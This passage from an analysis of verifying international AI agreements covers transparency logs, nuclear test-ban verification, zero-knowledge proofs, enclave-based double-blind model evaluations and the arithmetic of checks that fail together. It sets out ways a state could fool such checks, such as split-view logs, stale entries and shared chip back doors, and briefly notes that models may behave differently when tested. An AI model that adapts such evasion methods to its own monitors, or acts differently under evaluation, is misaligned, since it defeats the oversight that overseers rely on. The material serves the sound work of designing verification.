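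In 2011 somebody broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar and issued at least 531 false certificates. An attacker used one to intercept the connections of users in Iran. According to Laurie, DigiNotar had known about the break-in for more than a month. DigiNotar did not have records of all the false certificates, so the total may never be known. It went bankrupt that September.

Laurie and others at Google responded with Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for certificates. An authority submits each new certificate to several logs, and each log returns a signed promise to include it. A website's owner can watch the logs for certificates they never requested. The original standard, the IETF's *RFC 6962*, states that logs let the people affected detect false certificates but do not prevent them.

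Authorities take part because browsers reject certificates that lack these promises. Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires promises from two logs for a certificate valid for up to 180 days, and from three for a longer-lived one. At least two organisations must run the logs, so that a dishonest authority can't meet the requirement with the help of a single operator.

*Improved Digital Certificate Security* (Somogyi and Eijdenberg, 2015) reports that in September 2015 Google searched the logs and found a preliminary certificate for google.com that it had neither requested nor authorised. Symantec, the certificate authority, investigated and disclosed 23 unauthorised test certificates. Google staff then found several more in the logs with "a few minutes of work", according to *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015). Symantec looked again and found another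 164, plus 2,458 for addresses that nobody had registered.

Outsiders using a public record thus found cases that the company's own inquiry had missed. But Google also demanded an independent audit, partly to establish whether Symantec's employees could have obtained the secret keys for these certificates, which no one could determine from the logs.

A log also helps only if someone checks it. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian authority Fina issued 12 unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, a service for looking up web addresses run by the internet company Cloudflare. All 12 were in the public logs, but Cloudflare learned of them only in September 2025, from outsiders. In *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), Cloudflare admits that it failed to monitor its own certificates, although it sells this kind of monitoring to customers.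 Its system did not send alerts for numerical addresses, and it had left alerts off for some of its domains because it received too many to review by hand. Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had misused the certificates. It called the discovery lucky, because most programs that use this type of service don't require certificates to be logged, so Fina could have left them out.

Google is testing certificates that consist mainly of a proof of inclusion in a public tree, so an authority cannot issue one without logging it. Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) suggests that continuous public monitoring could "replace the function of annual third-party audits" of the authorities. That is plausible for certificates, because anyone can read them. But A's log would consist mostly of hashes, so outsiders could check that the entries had not changed but could not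 read the underlying data.

### Two versions of the same log

A dishonest operator could keep two trees, showing B a log that contains a certain entry and everyone else a log without it, with valid proofs for both. Apple forbids this in the certificate logs it accepts, but somebody has to compare the versions to catch a violation.

Independent witnesses can make the comparison. A witness stores the last root it signed for each log. When the operator presents a new root, the witness checks the proof that the log has only grown since then before signing it. An honest witness therefore never signs two conflicting versions. *Building a Transparent Keyserver* (Valsorda) describes a small log whose users accept a root only if two of three witnesses have signed it.

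If users require *k* signatures from *n* witnesses, two versions of the log need 2*k* signatures, so at least 2*k* − *n* witnesses must sign both. With two out of three, that is one witness, so a dishonest operator with one accomplice could get the second signature for each version from a different honest witness. Valsorda's organisation runs both the log and one of the three witnesses, so it could in principle do this unless the other two compared what they had signed. With four out of five, the operator would need three accomplices. Valsorda gives the example of requiring only three signatures out of ten. Two separate groups of honest witnesses could then sign different versions, so the people monitoring the log would need signatures from at least eight.

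B could run a witness and require its signature on every root that A publishes. Anyone who also required that signature would see the same log as B. Other countries would want another witness that neither A nor B controlled. But any witness whose signature is required can block the log by refusing to sign.

Running a witness takes few resources because it stores very little, but finding independent witnesses is harder. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* reports that custodians hold 15 purpose-built witness devices. One Google team, TrustFabric, is responsible for the whole network, so for anyone who distrusts Google, it is closer to one witness than to 15.

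The web still depends partly on trust in log operators. Sachde notes that browsers don't check whether operators have kept every promise to include a certificate in their logs. According to Feisty Duck, which publishes a security newsletter, most certificates go to logs run by only five organisations.

### Logs for AI in 2026

Developers who publish models can use logs to protect the people who download them. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has a standard for signing models. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes how the developer's software hashes every file in the model and lists the hashes in a manifest. The developer then signs the manifest. With Sigstore, a free signing service, the developer gets a short-lived certificate linked to its identity, and the signature and certificate go into a public log. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of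 ML* explains that a company can then watch the log for models that a rogue insider has released in its name.

Two large model-sharing sites, Nvidia's NGC and Google's Kaggle, had adopted the standard by July 2025, according to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025). It is unclear how many of their models are signed. OpenSSF also lets developers sign with their own keys, so the log is optional. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) still labelled the software "alpha" in October 2025. A signature shows who released a file, but not how the developer trained the model or which model a data centre is running.

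Apple uses a log in Private Cloud Compute, a commercial service that handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* says the company logs a measurement of all the code that runs on these servers, and that a user's device sends data only to servers whose attestation report matches a logged release. The device acts like a browser that rejects unlogged certificates. To spy on one customer with special server software, Apple would have to put that software in the public log first.

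Apple promises to publish each software image within 90 days of logging it, so a release can be in use for weeks before outsiders can examine it. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) cautions that such openness does not guarantee security either; someone still has to find the flaws. Apple also still uses human auditors, and says it commissioned an independent examination of its controls over how it prepares the servers.

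Google's similar service, Private AI Compute, also has a transparency log, which NCC Group (2025) reviewed. For the first release, Google relied on an external auditor to validate the design and promised to later give outsiders more ways to check it.

Logs of training checkpoints, test results and deployments are still mostly proposals. In a 2026 draft for the internet's main standards body, Sharif proposes a chain of signed records from the training data to each answer, in which each record refers to the one before. Sharif says no production system yet signs its answers in a way that ties them to a particular model version and its training data. Anyone may submit such a draft, so the submission does not show that companies or standards engineers support the idea.

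### A log for State A

Logging would require very few resources from A. If A produces a billion records of 1,000 tokens a day, it can put them in one tree and publish a 32-byte root at midnight. B then picks its sample, and A has to supply each chosen record along with a 960-byte proof that the record is in the tree. A would need to store about two billion hashes, or 64 gigabytes, for each day's tree. This procedure would meet the requirement that A fix its records before it knows which ones B will check.

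A could also log other hashes, for B or an auditor to use months or years later:

| A logs a hash of | What A can no longer do | What A can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Its filed model's weights | Claim later that it filed a different model | Serve another model |
| A test report | Rewrite the report after an accident | Enter a false score |
| Snapshots from a training run | Change the snapshots after B asks questions | Leave out the whole run |
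| Each day's answers | Alter an answer after B has chosen it | Keep some answers out of the records |

Suppose A logs a test report in March and one of its models causes a serious accident in September. An auditor can then demand the report and compare it with the March entry. If A says it has lost the file, that would have to count as a failed check, just as losing a decryption key would.

A could also log two reports in March, one with a passing result for the model and one with a failing result, and later produce whichever suited it. Either report would match a genuine entry, so the agreement should allow only one numbered entry for each test of each model, with corrections clearly marked.

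Another weakness is that A can mislead people with old entries. If the model passed in March but failed in June, A could show a customer the March result with a valid proof of inclusion. Valsorda notes that such a proof does not show that an entry is the latest on its subject. For now, a checker has to read the whole log to be sure, though he and others are working on an index that could prove this more efficiently. A could also hide new entries from B by continuing to show it last week's root. B can detect this if the witnesses timestamp their signatures.

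None of these rules ensures that the entries are true. Transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* warns that people easily forget to check the contents once they have checked that the log works properly. Website owners can spot a false certificate because they know which ones they requested, but B has no independent knowledge of A's test scores. An outside evaluator could recognise a false entry about tests it ran, but only if it could read the entry.

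The log also can't show that A entered everything. Certificate Transparency largely solves this problem because most browsers reject unlogged certificates. For claim 1, customers' software could similarly reject answers from a model that wasn't in the log, if attestation or something else showed which model had answered. Like B's undercover customers, this wouldn't help expose a secret training run.

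### What the entries reveal

Even hashes can reveal secrets, so A has to add a fresh random number to each entry before hashing it, as it does in a commitment. Otherwise B could find A's score on a 200-question test by hashing all 201 possible scores and seeing which one matches. A has to add a random number even to entries it never expects to reveal, because an inclusion proof for one entry also contains the hash of its neighbour.

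Random numbers don't work well for a register of chips. If B found a smuggled chip, it would want to know whether A had declared that serial number, but A could deny having an entry for it. A verifiable random function, which Valsorda's log uses for users' email addresses, would solve this problem. It is a kind of hash that only the holder of a secret key can compute but anyone can check, and it gives each serial number exactly one valid result. B could ask A for the result, check it and search the log, while outsiders could not work out the other serial numbers by guessing.

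Timing is harder to hide. If A logged a snapshot every hour during training, anyone could see when a run began, how long it lasted and whether it stopped early. Competitors might also infer an upcoming launch from a new model fingerprint. To hide this timing, A could publish one root at the same time every day, covering a private log padded to a fixed size with dummy entries. But A could then change that day's entries until it published the root. This would hardly matter for daily samples of answers, but after an accident A might have several hours to rewrite a test report.

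Mistakes in a public log are also permanent. Certera's *Chrome Policy Update 2026* warns companies that certificate logs can permanently expose the names of internal systems and unreleased products. A could limit the damage by showing the log only to B and the witnesses, but other countries would then have to trust A, B and the witnesses about what it contained.

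## Will political leaders believe a proof they cannot check?

State B's president will never run the program that checks State A's proofs, and probably could not follow an explanation of why it works. An article in Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, describes how A can run agreed code on its private data so that B "can be certain" of the result. But only a few cryptographers will have that certainty. An adviser tells the president that the proof is valid, and the president has to decide whether to believe the adviser. The proof therefore replaces trust in a neutral auditor with trust in B's own staff.

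However, a leader who relies on their own adviser is in a different position from one who shares an auditor with a rival. If A and B share an auditor, A needs to corrupt only that person to deceive B. If each side chooses its own experts and writes its own checking software, A has to corrupt people whom B selected and can replace. B can also have a second team check the same proof. Germany's constitutional court would not let citizens depend on experts to check elections, but a government, unlike an ordinary citizen, can hire as many experts as it likes.

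This reply assumes that B's experts want to find the right answer and that its leaders want to hear it. American and Soviet talks on nuclear testing give reason to doubt both.

### Three inspections or seven

In 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Underground tests were the main difficulty, because seismologists could not always tell them from earthquakes without visiting the site. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that by early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was offering three inspections a year and the United States was asking for seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and Daley writes that neither came from a seismologist.

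The American figure had partly scientific origins. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) traces an earlier quota of 20 to the idea of inspecting 20% of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory, which implies about 100 tremors a year. If five of those 100 were secret tests and inspectors chose sites at random, they would have a 68% chance of visiting at least one test with 20 inspections, 31% with seven and 14% with three. They could improve these odds by choosing the most suspicious tremors, such as those in places without earthquakes. But no calculation shows how large a risk of exposure would have deterred Khrushchev.

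Under President Eisenhower, the United States had rejected any inspection quota based on "a purely political decision", according to a document published by the human rights group ICAAD. Yet the American demand fell from 12–20 inspections to 8–10 and then to seven, and Burr and Montford report that President Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five. Khrushchev believed that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had proposed two to four inspections, but Dean insisted he had said eight to ten. Dean had been speaking informally and without an interpreter, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

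Better seismology would not have removed one of Khrushchev's reasons for refusing inspections. He wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". In July 1963 he withdrew even his offer of three inspections. The treaty signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground tests, the only ones that required inspections.

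Kennedy distinguished between his own experts and other people's. In September 1962, American and Soviet scientists jointly endorsed automatic seismic stations, or "black boxes", to monitor a test ban. Khrushchev welcomed the idea. In his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963), Kennedy replied that none of the American scientists had represented the government and none was a seismologist. He had earlier told Khrushchev that "my scientists" wanted many more stations than the two or three on offer. A joint statement by independent cryptographers might also fail to persuade B's president unless B's own agencies had taken part.

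### When a government's own experts mislead it

The next dispute was about measurement. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. American analysts estimated the size of Soviet tests from seismic waves, using a formula based mainly on explosions in Nevada. But the hot rock beneath Nevada weakens the waves, so an explosion of the same size in Kazakhstan produced a stronger signal, and analysts had to correct for the difference.

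*The Politics of Verification* (Van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that in 1977 a scientific panel advising the US Air Force recommended only about half the correction that the data suggested, because it did not want to underestimate Soviet tests. As a result, some tests near the limit appeared to exceed it. From 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations, although several reviews found no technical basis for the charge.

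Defence officials also misdescribed the uncertainty to Congress. The seismic method was then accurate to within a factor of two, so 95% of estimates for a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. The officials presented this range as room for Soviet cheating. But a 300-kiloton test had only one chance in 40 of measuring 150 kilotons or less, and an equal chance of measuring 600 or more. If the errors were independent, the chance of two such tests both appearing legal was one in 1,600.

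Van der Vink and Paine blame a conflict of interest. The institutions that judged whether the United States could verify a test ban opposed further limits on testing. Choosing its own experts protects B against a rival's bias, but those experts could have the same conflict of interest if they came from an intelligence agency that disliked the agreement or a laboratory that wanted to race ahead.

### What the 1988 experiments changed

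President Reagan wanted to replace seismic estimates with an American method called CORRTEX. Technicians lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and the speed at which the cable shortens indicates the size of the explosion. The US government said the method was accurate to within a factor of 1.3.

The two countries compared methods in the Joint Verification Experiment, which consisted of one explosion in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and another at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan on 14 September. Both teams brought their own equipment to each site, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *30 Years Since a Historic Breakthrough*. An official told the Los Angeles Times that the Nevada explosion cost $25 million and that its only purpose was to demonstrate the monitoring.

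According to press accounts, CORRTEX measured the American explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit, while the Soviet seismic stations measured 140. The American negotiator said the test was clearly below the limit. He may well have been right, since the CORRTEX readings exceeded the limit by less than the method's stated error. But American officials accepted measurement error as the explanation for their own test after years of treating similar readings of Soviet tests as likely violations.

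The White House said in September that the experiments had shown CORRTEX was effective and should allow the Soviet Union to accept its routine use (Reagan Library, 1988). The final protocol let the verifying side use CORRTEX-type measurements, seismic stations or both for any test planned above 50 kilotons, and each country sent its own nationals to do the work (University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, 1974). The US Senate approved the treaty unanimously in September 1990, and it took effect that December, 16 years after it was signed.

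Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, thought the main result was getting to know the American physicists rather than any monitoring procedure. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* credits the scientists' collaboration with making ratification possible. The two sides were still rivals, though, and Troy Wade, who took part in the negotiations on the American side, recalled in UNLV's *Interview with Troy Wade* (2004) that both delegations included intelligence agents.

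Van der Vink and Paine are less impressed with CORRTEX. It requires preparation at a declared site, so it cannot detect secret tests, as verifying a complete ban would have required. Paine was not neutral, since he worked for an environmental group that had placed seismic stations in the Soviet Union to support a ban. But Frank Gaffney, a recently departed Pentagon official who opposed a ban, wrote in 1988 that some in the government saw the method's limitations as virtues, because time spent on it made demands for a complete ban easier to resist.

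Opponents of an AI agreement could use zero-knowledge proofs in the same way. They could spend years perfecting proofs about A's declared model (claim 1) while nobody built the means to look for undeclared training (claim 3).

### Is the obstacle political or technical?

Panda and McKeon (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, argue from experience in nuclear policy that the main obstacles to strong verification have been political, both at home and between states. They accept that missing technology has also limited what negotiators could do. They support technical work on AI verification, but warn that even the best of it still has to be turned into a diplomatic agreement and a lasting institution. The Center for Humane Technology, a US advocacy group, takes nearly the opposite view, that countries agreed on nuclear limits largely because engineers built the technology to verify them.

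In nuclear test-ban negotiations, technology helped determine which agreements were possible, but not whether governments wanted one. The 1963 treaty covered only the tests that countries could monitor without inspectors. The Nixon and Ford administrations later accepted seismic estimates that were uncertain by a factor of two, while the Reagan administration called that level of precision inadequate even though seismic methods had improved.

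Daley describes how technical and political problems can make each other worse. Country A fears spying and restricts access, which leaves country B less certain. Opponents in B then cite this uncertainty to demand stricter checks, which expose more of A's secrets. Daley adds that a zero-knowledge protocol can limit what A reveals, but governments must still decide how much remaining risk to accept.

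Proofs could still weaken this cycle in one place. Each extra inspection in 1963 would have brought more potential spies into the Soviet Union. Suppose B checks a sample of 3,000 of A's records, and an opponent in B's parliament demands a 99% chance of catching violations that occur in only 0.01% of all the records. B would then need about 46,000 checks, which would cost roughly $3,000 at Sable's price. If the prover fully hides the weights, the extra checks would reveal nothing more about them. The cycle remains for claim 3, where stricter checks require more access to buildings and machines.

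Dong, writing from Beijing, argues that rivals should build the means of verification without waiting for trust. She says a safety pledge that outsiders can't verify does little to reassure Washington, while Beijing can't separate tests built around closed American models from the interests of the companies that make those models. She wants scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere to decide together what to test and what evidence to require. Her commentary is not Chinese government policy, but it shows that people on both sides support requiring proof rather than relying on promises. She concedes that where to draw red lines and where test data comes from will remain contentious, and that a one-off certificate is not enough for models that change quickly and may behave differently when tested.

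### Making a proof believable

A leader who can't follow the mathematics can still understand the result of a trial in which engineers try to cheat the system. A and B could build a small test data centre and give each other's engineers six months to get a false claim accepted. B's president would then hear that the country's best engineers had tried and failed, or how they had succeeded. Daley recommends that such trials use threat models agreed in advance, disclosed funding and independent replication. For sensitive trials, a panel trusted by both countries could publish the conclusions and keep the methods secret.

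A failed attack is limited evidence of security, however. An intelligence agency that finds a flaw may keep it secret to use later, and a prize is unlikely to be worth as much as a way to cheat on a treaty. Each side should therefore also run private trials and assume that its rival is doing the same.

Joint development gives both sides' experts practice with the system before their governments take fixed positions. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades testing ideas later used in the monitoring system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. AI changes too quickly for that pace, so Daley suggests short testing cycles that could begin unofficially.

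B can also have several teams write checking programs separately and accept a proof only if every program accepts it. But independent teams make some of the same mistakes. In 1986, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 programs that students had written separately from one specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain. If the shared specification leaves out a necessary check, every team may leave it out too.

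A machine-checked proof about the checking program itself can rule out many of these mistakes, including some kinds of bug that engineers have found in existing proof systems. B's engineers would write the checker in a language such as Lean, in which a computer can verify every step of a mathematical argument. They would then prove, roughly, that if the checker accepts a claim with more than a negligible chance, either the claim is true or the prover can solve a problem that cryptographers believe to be infeasible. A small program called the kernel checks this proof, so B doesn't have to trust the person or AI that wrote it.

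The fast program in daily use may differ from the one the theorem covers. Amazon's cloud division faced this problem with Cedar, its language for rules about who may access what. According to Lean's project pages, Amazon's engineers proved security properties of a model written in Lean, then tested the production code against that model. B could avoid this problem for its most important checks by running the proved version, even if it is slower.

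The theorem does not cover the cryptographic assumptions, the choice of predicate or the link to A's machines, so B's president would still need advice on them.

### A proof that nobody could read

Mathematicians have recently accepted a result on this kind of evidence. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture of 1859 about prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct the next day, after several independent checks. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, which would take more than five years to read at one line every ten seconds, day and night. A version of 76,000 lines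 did not appear until 25 November. Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that his computer checks confirmed both versions.

Mathematicians' confidence in computer-checked proofs has been building for years. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes how Lean, introduced in 2013, reduces the need for mathematicians to check their work repeatedly by hand. According to Lean's timeline, a public benchmark called the Lean Kernel Arena has compared independent proof checkers since April 2026. People still have to read the statement of a theorem, which is far shorter than the proof, because a checker can't confirm that it is the one they meant to prove.

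A state that suspects sabotage is harder to convince than mathematicians are. Most mathematicians already believed the Riemann hypothesis, while B starts out suspecting that A's claim is false. Alpöge had little to gain from a false proof that others would soon expose, but a few months of undetected cheating might be all A needs. A might also have the stronger AI and use it to search for flaws in the kernel. If A were the United States, B would notice that Lean began at Microsoft. B could write its own kernel and run it on its own simple chips, but its leaders would then have to trust the engineers who did this.

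A government that wanted to leave the agreement could exploit this suspicion by claiming to have secret evidence of a flaw in the proof system. Other leaders could not check that claim either, and after this autumn's rumours about cryptography many people might believe it. The agreement could require the accuser to forge a proof of an obviously false statement, chosen by the other side, within a fixed number of days. A successful forgery would show everyone that the system was broken without revealing the accuser's method.

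## Which combinations of auditors, proofs and hardware have been proposed or tried?

A leader who doubts a cryptographic proof may be more willing to believe it if inspectors and separate instruments support the same conclusion. No two states have yet built such a combined system. So far, researchers have only run safety tests inside enclaves, which keep the developer's model weights hidden from the testers and the testers' questions hidden from the developer.

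### A hidden model and agreed tests

In 2025, researchers at the University of Cambridge built the prototype described in *Attestable Audits*. It links claim 2 to claim 1, so a user can learn how the model answering them scored in its tests. An enclave loads the encrypted model and the auditor's encrypted tests, runs them and releases a single score. It also signs a statement that ties the score to hashes of the model, the test program and the questions, and this statement goes into a transparency log. An enclave that serves the model then checks the model's hash against the log and signs each answer together with the score.

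The design also handles compressed models, whose fingerprints differ from the originals'. An enclave can compress the model and sign a statement linking the two fingerprints.

For the trial, the researchers rented enclaves from Amazon and used Llama 3.1, a public model with 8 billion weights. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three standard tests, which covered general knowledge, toxic requests and summarising text. The enclaves had no GPU, so the model ran on ordinary processors.

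| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Score on the knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor with enclave, compressed model | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| Processor without enclave, compressed model | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| GPU without enclave, uncompressed model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The enclave version was about 110 times slower than the GPU and cost 48 times as much. The researchers report a cost ratio of 21.7, but this matches the processor without the enclave. Most of the slowdown came from running without a GPU. They expected GPU enclaves to cut the overhead to perhaps five times, and the overhead later measured on newer GPUs was a few per cent.

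The lower score is a problem for claim 2. Compression probably explains part of it, and a compressed model that does worse on a test of hacking skills might pass where the original would fail. Everyone also had to trust Amazon, which supplied the enclaves and housed the machines.

### From a stand-in to a commercial model

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops the free privacy software PySyft, had already tried a similar test across two organisations in 2024. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes how OpenMined worked with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. The test used GPT-2, a small public model, in place of Anthropic's secret models, and five rows of a biology dataset in place of the institute's secret tests.

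One side kept its model on its own server and the other kept its questions on its own server, each with a fake version that the other side could inspect. A researcher wrote the test program using the fakes, and both sides read and approved it. The real model and questions were then encrypted and sent to an enclave with an Nvidia H100 in Microsoft's cloud. The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the data, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run.

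In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a trial with a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). The auditing institute AVERI tested the model with prompts from the industry group MLCommons that no model had processed before. The prompts covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and AVERI's staff judged the answers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate set of secret prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore. In this trial, two organisations protected real secrets from each other, a stage the 2024 pilot never reached, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

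The trial left out an important part of its design, the restriction on hidden code. Both sides may want to hide parts of their programs as well as their data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) proposes that hidden code may call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. Google's software for running Gemini used its own functions, and rewriting it would have taken too much work. AVERI agreed to go ahead although it could not inspect all the code.

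Google owned the cloud as well as the model under test, and its services signed and checked the attestation report. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that AVERI had to trust Google more as a result. They argue that enclaves protect users who believe that the cloud company and the chip maker will not collude against them. Trusting the model's owner in this way may be acceptable to a tester who mainly fears that its questions will accidentally end up in training data, but not to State B, which expects State A to cheat.

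The technical report gives no test scores, and its figure for the slowdown, less than 5%, comes from Nvidia. As in 2024, the bottleneck was human work, this time legal agreements and code review. The US standards agency NIST is also working with OpenMined on tests that protect both sides' secrets.

### How the main plans divide the work

The plans for international agreements combine far more than enclaves and testers. Baker and colleagues propose six layers:

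| Layer | How it would expose cheating | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chips record traces of their work for a confidential check | B may not trust the supplier, and A may have to replace insecure chips |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted intercept data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips |
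| Analog sensors | Power use and similar measurements show whether declared work accounts for all the computing | The analysis has unsolved problems and probably needs separate trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations in confidence | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Employees' answers contradict each other | Accomplices may lie well |
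| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, hacking and intercepted messages | Other countries find the results hard to check |

Baker and colleagues think each layer could verify compliance by itself if states built it fully. The three layers that rely on people could provide some assurance with little preparation. A cheater could probably get around the other three until research makes substantial progress. Baker and colleagues say this progress will depend on investment, pilot programmes and deliberate attempts to break the systems.

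In July 2025, the Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* estimated that states could not yet verify rules about computing in data centres, but could do so after five years of serious effort. Devices outside the chips, such as network taps, might take only several months of focused work, while new features inside chips would take several years.

The Oxford researchers describe two technical routes. In one, the enclave features of existing chips produce commitments to the work the chips do, and in the other, devices on the network produce commitments to all the traffic. In both cases, A later reveals the underlying data only inside a neutral data centre that A and B have built and guard together, where programs check whether the work followed the rules. The researchers would add interviews and whistleblowers because states can organise them quickly, but unlike Baker and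 colleagues, they doubt that an agreement could rest on such methods alone.

In a US-China paper that the Safe AI Forum published in November 2026, Shih and colleagues divide the field into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Auditors inside a company would presumably belong to the first group, zero-knowledge proofs to the second and monitoring devices in data centres to the third. Shih and colleagues call the three approaches complementary and say the individual mechanisms vary in maturity. They think finding arrangements that both countries accept will take more research and testing, and work with public authorities and companies.

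A much stricter plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt progress towards AI that far exceeds human abilities. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep their chips in a monitored building. Inspectors would have continuous physical access at first, and tamper-resistant features in the chips would later reduce the need for visits. Scher and colleagues believe the plan would be technically sufficient if states adopted it today, but that the political will does not exist.

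In *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), a blogger who writes as David (in Somerville) and claims no expertise concludes that the technical tools are not ready. A treaty to pause training now would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. The data centres could reopen once the tools were ready.

A plan called AI 2040 would have states verify inference first and training later. In *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) warns against putting most of the technical and political effort into checks on inference alone, because they could support a complete pause on training but not an agreement that lets some training continue within limits.

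### When two checks fail together

All these plans combine imperfect checks on the assumption that several work better than one. The benefit is smaller if the same trick can defeat more than one of them.

Suppose A breaks the agreement, and B has two checks, one with a 20% chance of missing the violation and the other with a 30% chance. If the checks fail independently, both miss it in 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of cases. If every trick that defeats the better check also defeats the other, both miss it in 20% of cases, the same rate as with the better check alone.

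A shared chip maker can produce a result between these extremes. Say that one check is an attestation report from A's chips, and the other is a re-run of A's work on chips from the same manufacturer. In 10% of cases, A has a back door that defeats both. The miss rates of 20% and 30% already include those cases. In the other 90%, the checks fail independently, with chances of 0.10/0.90 and 0.20/0.90. The chance that both miss the violation is then

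0.10 + 0.90 × (0.10/0.90) × (0.20/0.90) ≈ 12%

which is twice the 6% that B might have expected. Adding a third check with a miss rate of 25% would bring the figure down to 1.5% if all three were independent. If the third check has the same back door, the figure is still 10.4%, and no number of further checks with that weakness can bring it below 10%.

A shared log causes the same problem. B might demand zero-knowledge proofs for some of A's records and re-run others, but neither method can detect an answer that A never logged. A network tap would help because it keeps its own record of the traffic.

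Some of the layers in the plans can fail together. Whistleblower programmes and interviews both fail if A tells only a few loyal people about its secret project. The two Oxford routes use different hardware to make the commitments, but both end in the neutral data centre, so a flaw there would undermine both.

Practical constraints can also add to the parties that users must trust. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes a chat system that uses a GPU enclave to keep conversations secret from the cloud company. The available hardware ran on Microsoft's closed software, so the demonstration required trust in Microsoft as well as the chip makers.

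### One alarm or two

B also needs a rule for what to do when its checks disagree. Suppose the two independent checks raise false alarms in 2% and 3% of the periods when A behaves honestly.

| B treats A as a suspect if | Violations missed | Honest periods flagged |
|---|---|---|
| either check raises an alarm | 6% | 4.9% |
| both checks raise an alarm | 44% | 0.06% |

B could use the stricter test for deciding when to ask questions, and wait for both alarms before it imposes a penalty.

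This choice exists only when two checks cover the same violation. For claim 1, a zero-knowledge proof shows that the filed model produced an answer, and a network tap shows that the answer came out of the named data centre. B needs both facts, so A can cheat by defeating either tool. If A has a 20% chance of forging the proof and, independently, a 30% chance of getting around the tap, it has a 44% chance of being able to cheat. To reduce this risk, B needs a separate backup for each tool.

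Running an audit on several enclaves makes it harder for A to cheat but easier for an attacker to steal A's secrets. The Cambridge researchers suggest using enclaves from different manufacturers, so that each party can rely on the one it trusts. Suppose there are three, each with an independent 5% chance of having an exploitable flaw. If B accepts a result only when all three agree, A has to forge all three reports, and the chance that it can is about one in 8,000. But all three enclaves hold A's weights, and breaking any one of them is enough to leak the weights, so the risk of a leak rises from 5% with one enclave to 14% with three.

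### The case against hybrids

A combination can inherit the faults of all its parts. If an expert signs a verdict and A then proves in zero knowledge that it holds the signature, B has to worry both that the expert was bribed and that the circuit is missing an equation. Baker and colleagues concede that researchers do not yet clearly know how to combine mechanisms without creating new vulnerabilities.

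Combinations can also make it harder to tell who is responsible for a failure. If AVERI's prompts had leaked during the Gemini trial, the fault might have been in Google's uninspected code, its cloud service, OpenMined's software, or the chips from Intel and Nvidia. Each organization could have blamed the others. People may also check less carefully if they expect someone else to catch mistakes.

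These are good reasons to keep a system small, but A and B still have to combine some methods, because a proof cannot reveal a hidden building and inspectors cannot read a trillion tokens a day. Brundage and colleagues start from human audits but also require attestation and logs for their strictest level.

A and B can limit the confusion by listing the ways to cheat and, for each one, the check that should catch it and the office that must explain an alarm. They should also let engineers attack the whole system, since testing each device alone may miss a gap between two of them. They should leave out anything the agreement does not need. Amodo notes that some verification tools serve several rules while others serve only one, and asks governments and companies to say which claims matter most.

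### An arrangement for the three claims

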